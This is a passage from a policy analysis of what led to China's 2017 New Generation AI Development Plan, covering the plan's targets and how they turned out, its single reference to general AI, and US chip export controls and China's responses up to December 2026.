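American policy is the other possible trigger. In October 2016 the Obama administration published reports on the future of AI and on federal research strategy, followed by a third on AI and the economy. Chinese readers noticed quickly. By 24 October, *Tech savvies' views on China's AI 'fever'* (Liu 2016) was asking Chinese entrepreneurs about the White House finding that China had overtaken the United States in journal articles mentioning deep learning. Baidu searches for AI also jumped that month. Ding connects the jump to the reports, but Beijing was hosting the World Robot Conference at the same time.

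The reports came at least a month too late to prompt the decision to write a plan, and Chinese scientists had already been asking for one. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016) records that Tan Tieniu, a leading AI researcher, called on 26 August for a plan covering the next decade or longer. The academy's expert committee met six days later. However, the White House had prepared its reports partly in public, with open workshops from May 2016, so Xu's group could have known that an American strategy was coming. Nothing in Li's account suggests that this mattered to them.

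The White House reports also came too late to set the plan's research agenda, because the Chinese Academy of Engineering had already chosen the plan's technical core. According to the Fudan notice, the experts meant to work on big-data AI, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, human-machine hybrids and autonomous unmanned systems. The published plan lists the same five as the main directions of AI development.

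Li said that the plan's drafters had studied other countries' AI plans and the methods of large foreign companies, and that the main lesson was how much those companies valued talented people. The plan opens with the observation that the major developed countries were rushing out AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security. Ding cites analysts who saw similarities between the Chinese plan and the three American reports. He also quotes a book by researchers at Tencent and a government institute, who wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy.

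The reports were therefore probably a model for parts of the plan. They may also have strengthened the case for making AI a megaproject in February 2017, since officials could now point out that the US government had a research strategy. Ding also warns against "mirror-imaging", or assuming that another government reacts to events as one's own would. American analysts are probably quicker than most to conclude that a Chinese document was based on an American one.

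### A trigger for something already under way

The Seoul match was probably a trigger for the 2017 plan. Two advisers said it had impressed politicians, scientists used it in their arguments, and the leadership accepted a proposal for a national programme within months. Jeffrey Ding, quoted in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, called it "a watershed moment" because people all over China had seen it.

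The case that AlphaGo was the underlying cause is much weaker. The State Council had listed AI among its Internet Plus fields in 2015, and the heads of Baidu and iFlytek were asking for a national strategy around the time of the match. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. Ding cites figures showing that more Chinese AI companies started up between 2014 and 2016 than in all the years before, a boom that began at least a year before AlphaGo beat any professional. The academicians could turn a proposal into a plan quickly because China already had megaprojects, an engineering academy that advised the government, and a leader who wanted growth from new technology.

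Without the Seoul match, Chinese scientists could still have pointed to the White House reports by October 2016, and to steady improvements in speech and face recognition. A national AI plan would probably have come a few months later than it did, or perhaps a year or two, and might have ranked lower among the state's priorities. This is a guess, because no public record shows what the leaders discussed when they accepted Xu's proposal.

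## The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued a national strategy for AI, with targets running to 2030. The plan starts by assessing China's position and ends by assigning tasks to specific bodies. It is the fullest public statement from before ChatGPT of what the Chinese state wanted from AI, so it is the best source for judging whether the state wanted general AI.

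The plan's opening sentence predicts that AI will profoundly change human society and the world, echoing Xi's written instructions on AI. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018), a lecture to senior legislators, Tan Tieniu dated similar words of Xi's to July 2016. Xu Kuangdi's group proposed its national AI programme the same month, though Tan does not say which came first.

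The plan calls AI a "new focus of international competition" and a "new engine of economic development", in DigiChina's translation. It cites slowing growth and the difficulty of reforming old industries as reasons for needing a new engine, and expresses hope that AI will help with an ageing population and a strained environment. According to the plan, China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. It also says that China lacked major original results in theory and algorithms, lagged badly in high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

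### The targets and how they turned out

The State Council set three stages, each with a general aim, two output targets and a step towards regulation.

| Year | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI safety |
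| 2030 | World-leading overall; the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete legal and ethical system |

Ding explains that the output figures refer to gross output, which adds sales between businesses to sales to final customers and so exceeds an industry's contribution to GDP. He also calls the line between core and related industries fuzzy. His best guess, based on the 2016 three-year plan, is that "core" covered basic research, chips, sensors and general techniques such as computer vision, while robots and smart cars counted as related.

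The 2020 target was very ambitious if the industry was as small as some people thought. Ding used an estimate by the Chinese market research firm iiMedia of 10 billion yuan in output in 2016 and about 15 billion expected in 2017. On those numbers, the State Council wanted tenfold growth in three years. Ding warned that the planners might have had a different estimate in mind. Xinhua's *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018) cites a conference document that put the 2017 figure above 70 billion. By that estimate, the industry only had to double.

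By the end of 2019 the core industry had reached 51 billion yuan, according to a vice minister of industry quoted in Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). This was a third of the target, with a year to go. iiMedia's *Report on China's AI Industry in the New Infrastructure Era* (2020) gives about the same figure. Xinhua (2021) then reported 303.1 billion yuan for 2020, twice the target, citing a data centre under a government research institute. It also reported growth of 15.1 per cent that year. That implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times the vice minister's figure, so the institute must have been counting a much wider industry.

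The ministry's later figures suggest that the core industry missed its 2020 target. In June 2022 the industry minister put its value above 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). A later Global Times article cites ministry data showing growth of 700 per cent between 2019 and 2022. That much growth from the 2019 figure of 51 billion yuan gives 408 billion, so the ministry seems to have treated its figures for the two years as one series. At a constant growth rate, the industry would have been worth about 100 billion yuan in 2020, two-thirds of the target.

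The 2025 target, by contrast, was met three years early. In January 2026 the ministry estimated the core industry's value in 2025 at over 1.2 trillion yuan, as reported in Caixin's *China’s AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026). The minister repeated the figure in March, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). This is three times the 2025 target and above the 2030 target.

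Much of this growth is surely real, but officials have probably also stretched the definition of the AI industry. A state research centre had forecast only 600 billion yuan for 2026, according to Global Times, and Shanghai alone was aiming for an AI industry of 400 billion by 2025, as much as the State Council had wanted from the core industry nationwide. DeepSeek's R1 model is better evidence that China reached the plan's general aim for 2025, and DeepSeek did not exist when the State Council wrote the plan.

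### Five research directions

The scientific part of the plan rests on the five directions that the Chinese Academy of Engineering had chosen for its AI 2.0 programme:

- Big-data intelligence turns large amounts of data into knowledge and decisions. AlphaGo was the academy's favourite example.
- Cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and video, much as people combine their senses.
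- Crowd intelligence organises many people and machines over the internet. One example was EyeWire, a game in which 165,000 volunteers helped map nerve cells.
- Hybrid intelligence joins people and machines in one system, as in robot-assisted surgery.
- Autonomous systems include drones, driverless vehicles and automated factories.

The plan adds longer-term research on advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing, because these might change the whole approach to AI. Its goals include machine vision better than human sight, and hybrid systems whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The second goal describes people and machines working together, so a doctor using a good diagnostic program might meet it, even though the wording suggests AGI.

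### The phrase on general AI

The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* occurs once in the plan's Chinese text, in a box listing eight areas of basic theory. The item on big-data intelligence ends with "data-driven *tongyong rengong zhineng* mathematical models and theories". Nothing else in the plan explains the phrase.

The phrase could mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, as usual, but *tongyong* could also describe the mathematical models here instead of the AI, which would make them "general models for AI". DigiChina's translators, who knew Chinese technology policy well, wrote "common AI data models and theories". The drafters also used *tongyong* for ordinary software, a computing architecture and crowd intelligence methods, and in each case it plainly means usable for many purposes.

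Even if the drafters did mean AGI, they made it only one research topic among dozens, with no deadline, budget or responsible ministry. None of the plan's three stages includes it. The closest milestone to it is a breakthrough by 2025 in AI that can learn autonomously, which is much less ambitious. The phrase could show that someone involved in the drafting knew of the idea and wanted scientists to be able to apply for grants to study it, but it is not evidence that China's leaders adopted AGI as a goal in 2017.

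### What Pan Yunhe believed

Pan Yunhe, the engineer who later headed the plan's advisory committee, set out the thinking behind AI 2.0 in his 2016 article. He wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields, but that they were "unlikely" to do so in general intelligence "in the next 60 years". He gave no argument for the number. AI was 60 years old at the time, so he may have assumed that progress would continue at the same slow pace.

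Pan knew about the warnings. After describing AlphaGo's victory, he wrote in one sentence that several famous scientists had told newspapers that AI could end the human race, or that computers would overtake people within 100 years. The news reports he cited for both statements are about one scientist, Stephen Hawking. Pan used the warnings to show how much attention AI was getting. He neither endorsed nor rebutted them, and his next paragraph is about a *Scientific American* article on AI's revival.

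Pan based his case for a national programme on the history of failed ones. Japan had spent 850 million dollars between 1982 and 1992 on a computer that was supposed to reason, without solving the main technical problems. An American project called Cyc had tried to enter all human common sense by hand, and search engines overtook it. Pan concluded that AI failed when it did not suit the information available at the time, and that social demand drove it more strongly than research did. By 2016 phones and sensors were producing vast amounts of data, and cities, hospitals and factories wanted to use it. More than 330 Chinese cities were building "intelligent city" systems, in a market worth over 80 billion yuan. Sales of industrial robots had risen 54 per cent in 2014.

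Pan also argued that the field's goal had changed. Researchers had once tried to simulate human intelligence with a computer, but he thought they should now build systems that combined machines with people, networks and whole cities. On this view, AGI was an old ambition that the field was leaving behind rather than the natural end of AI research.

Pan cannot speak for everyone who worked on the plan, but its text closely fits his outlook. If any of the drafters expected AGI soon, they had little effect on the text.

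### Soldiers, police and regulators

The plan has one paragraph on military uses of AI, with no targets of its own. It calls for AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment, and for civilian researchers to join military projects. This followed the existing policy of military-civil fusion, under which the military and civilian sectors share technology.

The plan covers social control in more detail. According to the plan, AI could track changes in how groups of people think and feel, and would be "irreplaceable" in maintaining social stability. The plan calls for police products that combine video analysis with biometric identification, better cameras in important public places, and a social credit system that uses AI and blockchain. Police were already buying AI products. New America reported in early 2018 that public security authorities were deploying facial recognition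 nationwide, and that the Politburo member in charge of law enforcement wanted to use AI to improve the state's ability to make predictions.

The plan repeatedly calls for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". It lists the risks as lost jobs, damage to law and social ethics, invasion of privacy and strain on international norms. It directs officials to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It also calls for codes of conduct for designers, tests of algorithms, supervision of both design and use, and research on who is liable when AI causes harm. Triolo and Webster, in the brief by Creemers and colleagues, thought it unusually far-sighted to plan for regulation so early.

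Only one phrase in the plan comes close to expressing a fear that machines might turn on people. In a passage on global governance, the plan lists "robot alienation" (*jiqiren yihua*) among the problems that countries should study together, but does not define it. *Yihua* can mean that something becomes foreign or hostile to its makers, so the phrase might refer to robots escaping control, though a philosopher trained in Marxism could read it as a point about labour. The word "controllable" is not clear evidence of that fear either, because Chinese officials also use it for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Tan uses it in both senses in the same lecture.

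The plan shows more concern about public opinion than about machines escaping human control. It tells officials to publicize AI's achievements through the media until its healthy development becomes a consensus across society.

### Four readings of the plan

Creemers's view that the plan was "not a moonshot" fits most of the text, which covers subjects as varied as smart farms, smart courts and care for the elderly. He compared it with China's earlier drive to computerise government, which also had many conflicting aims and produced mixed results. He thought the plan's drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, so it was a mistake to treat it as a scheme for world domination.

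Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military who wrote another part of the same brief, emphasized strategic competition more. She saw the plan as an effort to gain an advantage over the United States, perhaps by shifting the competition to brain-inspired or quantum computing. The plan encouraged companies to buy foreign firms and universities to recruit scientists from abroad, and Kania expected the armed forces to use any resulting technology. The plan's diagnosis supports her reading, because it discusses international competition before the economy.

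Her reading and Creemers's are compatible. The drafters could want both to compete with America and to shorten hospital queues, and the plan's list of aims was long enough to include both. Neither reading requires the drafters to have believed in AGI.

Triolo and Webster's explanation, that a declining science ministry used AI to stay relevant, accounts for some of the plan's administrative details. The State Council put the office for carrying out the plan inside that ministry. It did not mention the planning ministry, the industry ministry or the internet regulator in this role, although Ding notes that all three had shared responsibility for the 2016 plan. The industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan in December 2017. Ding took this as an early sign of a struggle over who would run AI policy. That struggle may be one reason the plan covers so much, since a ministry that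 links AI to every other field can claim a role in all of them.

In early 2018 Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich argued in their New America essay that the government was taking advantage of an AI boom that private companies had started. They noted that earlier national campaigns for the internet of things, from 2008, and for big data, from 2013, had faded. They doubted that plans and industrial parks would make much difference where companies already led, and thought the state could contribute more in basic theory and chips.

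### Carrying out the plan

The science ministry launched the plan's implementation on 15 November 2017. Ben Murphy, who profiled the advisory committee for CSET, describes a promotion office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. Three military organisations had seats in the office, according to New America. Pan's advisory committee had 27 members, including 17 from the two academies and five from companies. Murphy found reports of only two events that the whole committee attended, the launch and a meeting in February 2019. Its members may have given advice separately, but the committee does not seem to have been directing a crash programme.

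In the same month the ministry named four companies to a "national team" and assigned each a field. Alibaba got smart cities, Baidu driverless vehicles, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech recognition. All four were already working in these fields, and Triolo and Goodrich thought officials were keen to take credit for that work. This is probably the best evidence for their reading. The title gave a company official backing and an incentive to open its platform to others, but did not change what the company was trying to build.

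Other bodies turned the plan into shorter-term tasks. DigiChina's *Translation: Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018) describes the industry ministry's action plan, which set measurable goals for 2020, as one of several documents that added detail to the plan. CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation* covers a 2018 scheme in which companies could apply for support in 16 areas, including drones, medical devices and AI chips. All 16 were products or components, and general AI was not among them.

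Local governments moved quickly, some of them before the State Council issued the plan. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month ahead of it. Shanghai, Wuhan, Chengdu and several provinces also issued AI policies, and a development zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. In 2018, Tan complained to the legislators that local governments and investors had swarmed into AI after AlphaGo's victory because they thought AI could do anything, and he warned of a bubble.

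Central government funding for research was modest. In its *Guide to Project Applications for 2020*, the Ministry of Science and Technology offered 560 million yuan, roughly 80 million dollars, for 22 research tasks under the plan's megaproject. Teams working on key technologies or applications had to find at least twice as much money elsewhere. By comparison, in October 2017 Alibaba had announced 15 billion dollars for research on AI and related technology. The ministry's call was only one of several sources of public money, but a state that thought winning in AI would be decisive would probably have spent more.

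The ministry was still using the academy's five directions in 2020. The first topic in a draft guide to that year's projects is a neural network modelled on the brain, with at least a million artificial neurons and the ability to learn from far fewer labelled examples. The draft calls for systems that can transfer what they learn to new tasks, so some public money went towards more general abilities. It presents these abilities as a way round the weaknesses of existing neural networks, and does not describe a machine that could do everything a person can.

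### The Politburo session of October 2018

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University and a member of Pan's committee. Xinhua's account, in DigiChina's *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), covers Xi's remarks at length but mentions Gao's opinions and suggestions without describing them.

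Xi said that AI had a "lead goose" effect, meaning that progress in AI would pull other technologies and industries forward. He called faster development of AI a strategic way to gain the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier and China to control the core technologies itself. Most of his examples were economic or social, such as manufacturing, elder care, transport and public security. He repeated the plan's aim of secure, reliable and controllable AI and asked for analysis of potential risks. Xinhua's account has nothing on general AI or on machines that might surpass people.

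The session confirms that AI had become a national priority, and it signaled this to every lower official. Gao may have discussed AGI, but Xi did not address it in the remarks that Xinhua published.

Tan's lecture gives a better idea of what senior officials were hearing about AGI that autumn. He called all-round human-level intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of the field and described the move from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend. To show that others were pursuing general AI, he cited the White House's 2016 research strategy, DeepMind and a new Microsoft laboratory. But he said general AI was "still in its starting phase" and that unrealistic goals had caused the field's earlier slumps. He included the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years in a list of popular misconceptions.

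By the end of 2018, Chinese legislators had heard about AGI from Tan, a senior scientist, who told them not to expect it soon. He spoke more urgently about chips and basic software. The United States had recently banned sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and he said China must not suffer the same disaster in AI.

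## US chip export controls as a cause of Chinese attention

The United States began withholding some processors from China in 2015, three years before Tan Tieniu warned Chinese legislators about the American ban on sales to ZTE. It later cut off Huawei, and in October 2022 it restricted the chips that companies use to train AI. If Chinese leaders learned from these export controls that AI was important, American policy is one cause of China's turn towards it. The AI safety community may be another, because some of the officials behind the 2022 controls had links to it.

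### Why AI needs chips that China cannot make in quantity

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, which takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs) do thousands of these calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs the most popular ones. Developers link thousands of GPUs together, so it also matters how fast each chip reads memory and exchanges data with other chips. A company with older chips can compensate by using more of them, but it pays more for electricity and waits longer for results.

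Chinese companies can design capable AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line, but they struggle to manufacture enough of them. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from shipping any to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older ASML machines and exposes each layer several times, which is slow and spoils more chips. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, most of which comes from two South Korean companies and one American one.

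An American export control requires exporters to get a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need one and how officials review applications. Officials nearly always refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", while an exporter has a real chance under case-by-case review. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to sell them even goods that others can buy freely.

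The bureau sets performance thresholds for AI chips. The main measure is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

American law also covers many goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory used American machines or software, as nearly all advanced factories do. In January 2025 the bureau extended the rule to some AI models trained abroad on such chips, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

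### Chip policy before the controls

China's government had wanted its own chip industry for decades, and had made advanced chips a megaproject in 2006. In June 2014 the State Council issued guidelines for the industry, and that September the government set up a national chip fund of 138.7 billion yuan, then about $22 billion. China was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 had also given security officials a reason to distrust foreign hardware.

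In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying that they had used American processors for work on nuclear weapons. It then refused to let Intel supply chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer at the time. In June 2016 China took first place again with Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese processors. Chinese engineers had already been developing this line of processors for years, though some accounts present TaihuLight as a reply to the American refusal. The refusal probably helped the engineers' case for funding.

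### ZTE and Huawei

On 16 April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE, which employed about 75,000 people, halted its main operations. President Trump lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine. The ban had nothing to do with AI, but it showed that Washington could shut down a large Chinese company by withholding parts.

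Xi told the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering in May 2018 that China could not get key technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them. *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, ran a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could use to "strangle" China.

Huawei was a much bigger target. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 used the foreign direct product rule to stop factories abroad from making chips to its designs. Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its phone processors and its Ascend AI chips. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021.

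The Chinese government responded with money and tax breaks. It launched a second national chip fund, of 204 billion yuan, in October 2019. In August 2020 the State Council exempted the most advanced chip factories from corporate income tax for ten years. A month later the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the academy would turn America's list of restricted technologies into its own list of research tasks. The five-year plan of March 2021 made self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support" for national development. AI came first and chips third in the plan's list of frontier technologies.

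News reports described officials raising money for the second fund in March 2018, six weeks before the ZTE ban, so the fund did not begin as a response to the Huawei listing. The American measures may still have made it larger or made the money easier to raise.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its export controls from particular companies to all of China. Chips needed a licence for export to China if they scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Commerce Department also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

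Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips and kept selling them. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the test for link speed. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023), officials said the new rules closed loopholes and were meant to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies now needed licences as well. Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to stay within the new limits.

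| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Status for China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Slower links to satisfy the 2022 rules; restricted from October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Slower links to satisfy the 2022 rules; restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Designed for the 2023 rules; blocked in April 2025, allowed again in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
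| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, along with 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. The following month it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

China's responses escalated. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in May 2023 told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. That summer it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and added graphite three days after the American rules of October 2023. It banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after the December 2024 rules. Four Chinese industry associations meanwhile said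 American chips were no longer safe or reliable and advised their members to buy elsewhere.

In May 2024 the government set up its third chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Reuters had reported in December 2022 that officials were considering a package of more than a trillion yuan, but the government never announced one. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. People close to the project compared it to the Manhattan Project.

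### The reversals over the H20 and H200

The second Trump administration treated chips partly as something to bargain with. It halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that his remark offended Chinese leaders.

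By then the Chinese government was more reluctant than the US government to see Nvidia's chips sold in China. At the end of July, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip could be secretly tracked or switched off. Officials discouraged companies from ordering the H20, and in September told the largest ones to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported, they told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

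In December 2025 Trump agreed to sell China the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review applications case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, over four times the 2022 threshold. China could receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers had received, and an American laboratory had to test samples before export. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

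In July an American official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also licensed imports case by case, and the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August. The United States had approved up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

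Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter. It stopped shipping them in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The halt came a day after the administration issued another rule. The controls on physical exports had not stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap.

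| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips to China | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| H200-class chips from the United States to China | Licence needed, case-by-case review; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Chips for foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
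| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules |

Data centres already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rental rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos to users. The bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad dates from 2023, and the bureau had to confirm in May 2026 that it still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

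The November rule requires a licence, reviewed case by case, for renting large numbers of restricted chips, so a lenient administration could still approve many rentals. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the rule as a prohibition.

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling China its immersion lithography machines, the older type that SMIC depends on. The Chip Security Act would require chips to be tracked abroad, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. China had already condemned the plan to attach these measures to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported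 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their differences over chips, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The two governments now argue about AI models as well as chips. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called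 it one factor among several.

### Attention to chips and attention to AI

A country that loses its supply of chips will spend more on making them, regardless of its interest in AI. The evidence for this effect is strong. Each round of controls brought more funding, stronger language about self-reliance or more pressure to buy Chinese, often within days.

The controls might also have worked as a signal. They cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington thought AI would decide the contest between the two countries. American officials encouraged that conclusion. Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. After the November 2026 rule, John Moolenaar, chair of the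 House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in the "AI race".

It is much harder to show that the US controls changed Chinese leaders' views of AI. China's responses to the US measures against ZTE and Huawei are weak evidence about AI, because the dispute was then about telecoms. After October 2022, most of the publicly known funding still went into chips. The first large national AI fund, of about 60 billion yuan, dates from January 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, which could also have prompted it.

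The 2022 rules were partly a reaction to Chinese ambition. When the Commerce Department announced them, one of its officials, Thea Kendler, cited as a reason China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, a target in the 2017 plan. The rules could therefore hardly have been what first made AI a national priority for Beijing. Chinese leaders may still have learned from the controls how much computing power the best AI would need.

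The sales of the H20 and H200 then weakened the signal, because a government that believed these chips would decide who got AGI would be unlikely to sell them for a 25 per cent tariff. Chinese officials limited purchases of chips that the country's own AI companies wanted, which is just as hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI was near and would be decisive. They were planning for a long contest, perhaps accepting a few years of weaker AI to build a domestic chip industry, or expecting Washington to cut off the supply again.

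### Did self-reliance come first?

China was already pursuing technological self-sufficiency before the controls, which is an obvious objection to treating them as a cause. The 2006 megaproject, the 2014 fund and Xi's 2014 warning against becoming a "technological vassal" all came before the US blocked exports of Intel's processors. Made in China 2025, published three years before ZTE's troubles, aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. Xi's call to the Party congress in October 2022 to win the battle for core technologies came nine days after the new rules, but officials had been drafting his report for months.

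The controls changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the aims of the state. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies bought from Nvidia because its chips and software were better, and Chinese chipmakers had trouble finding customers. The controls made relying on foreign chips a business risk and gave Huawei a guaranteed market. They also gave officials who favoured self-reliance an argument that was hard to rebut.

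Chinese companies have still not fully accepted domestic chips. McGuire writes that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China, bought billions of dollars' worth of them after Alibaba committed to being its main customer. If companies will go to such lengths for American chips, the shift to Chinese ones depends heavily on official pressure as well as on American rules. Self-reliance was a long-standing policy, and the controls made it more urgent and more expensive. I doubt the 344 billion yuan fund of 2024 would have been nearly as large without them.

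### Who argued for the 2022 controls

Whether the safety community indirectly drew Beijing's attention to AI through the 2022 export controls depends on who wanted the controls and why. The Commerce Department's official reasons were that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, and to watch its own citizens. In April 2021 the department had already put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List for helping the military, around the time the Washington Post reported that one Chinese centre was simulating hypersonic missiles.

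Military thinkers had also been arguing for export controls because of AI. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in chipmaking. The commission was chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, with Robert Work, who had run the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, as vice-chairman.

There were commercial motives both for and against the controls. Nvidia and the equipment makers stood to lose sales and mostly opposed them. But the 2022 rules also restricted equipment for making ordinary memory chips. That restriction had little to do with training AI, but it covered a market where Chinese companies were starting to threaten Micron.

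People with links to the safety community were present throughout. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, served on Schmidt's commission and then held a senior technology post in the White House. Three of his colleagues, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan, also joined the Biden administration. Khan had spent years identifying the machines and materials China could not make for itself. In a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, he and Carrick Flynn argued that democracies should use export controls to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. Their argument started from China's heavy spending on its own chip industry, so this was another case of Americans reacting to Chinese policy.

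Their published case rested on security and human rights, not on a forecast of AGI, though some of their private views may have gone further. Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, told the New York Times in March 2025 that AGI was coming soon and that the United States needed to stay ahead for its national security. But he said this two and a half years after the rules, and ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations in between.

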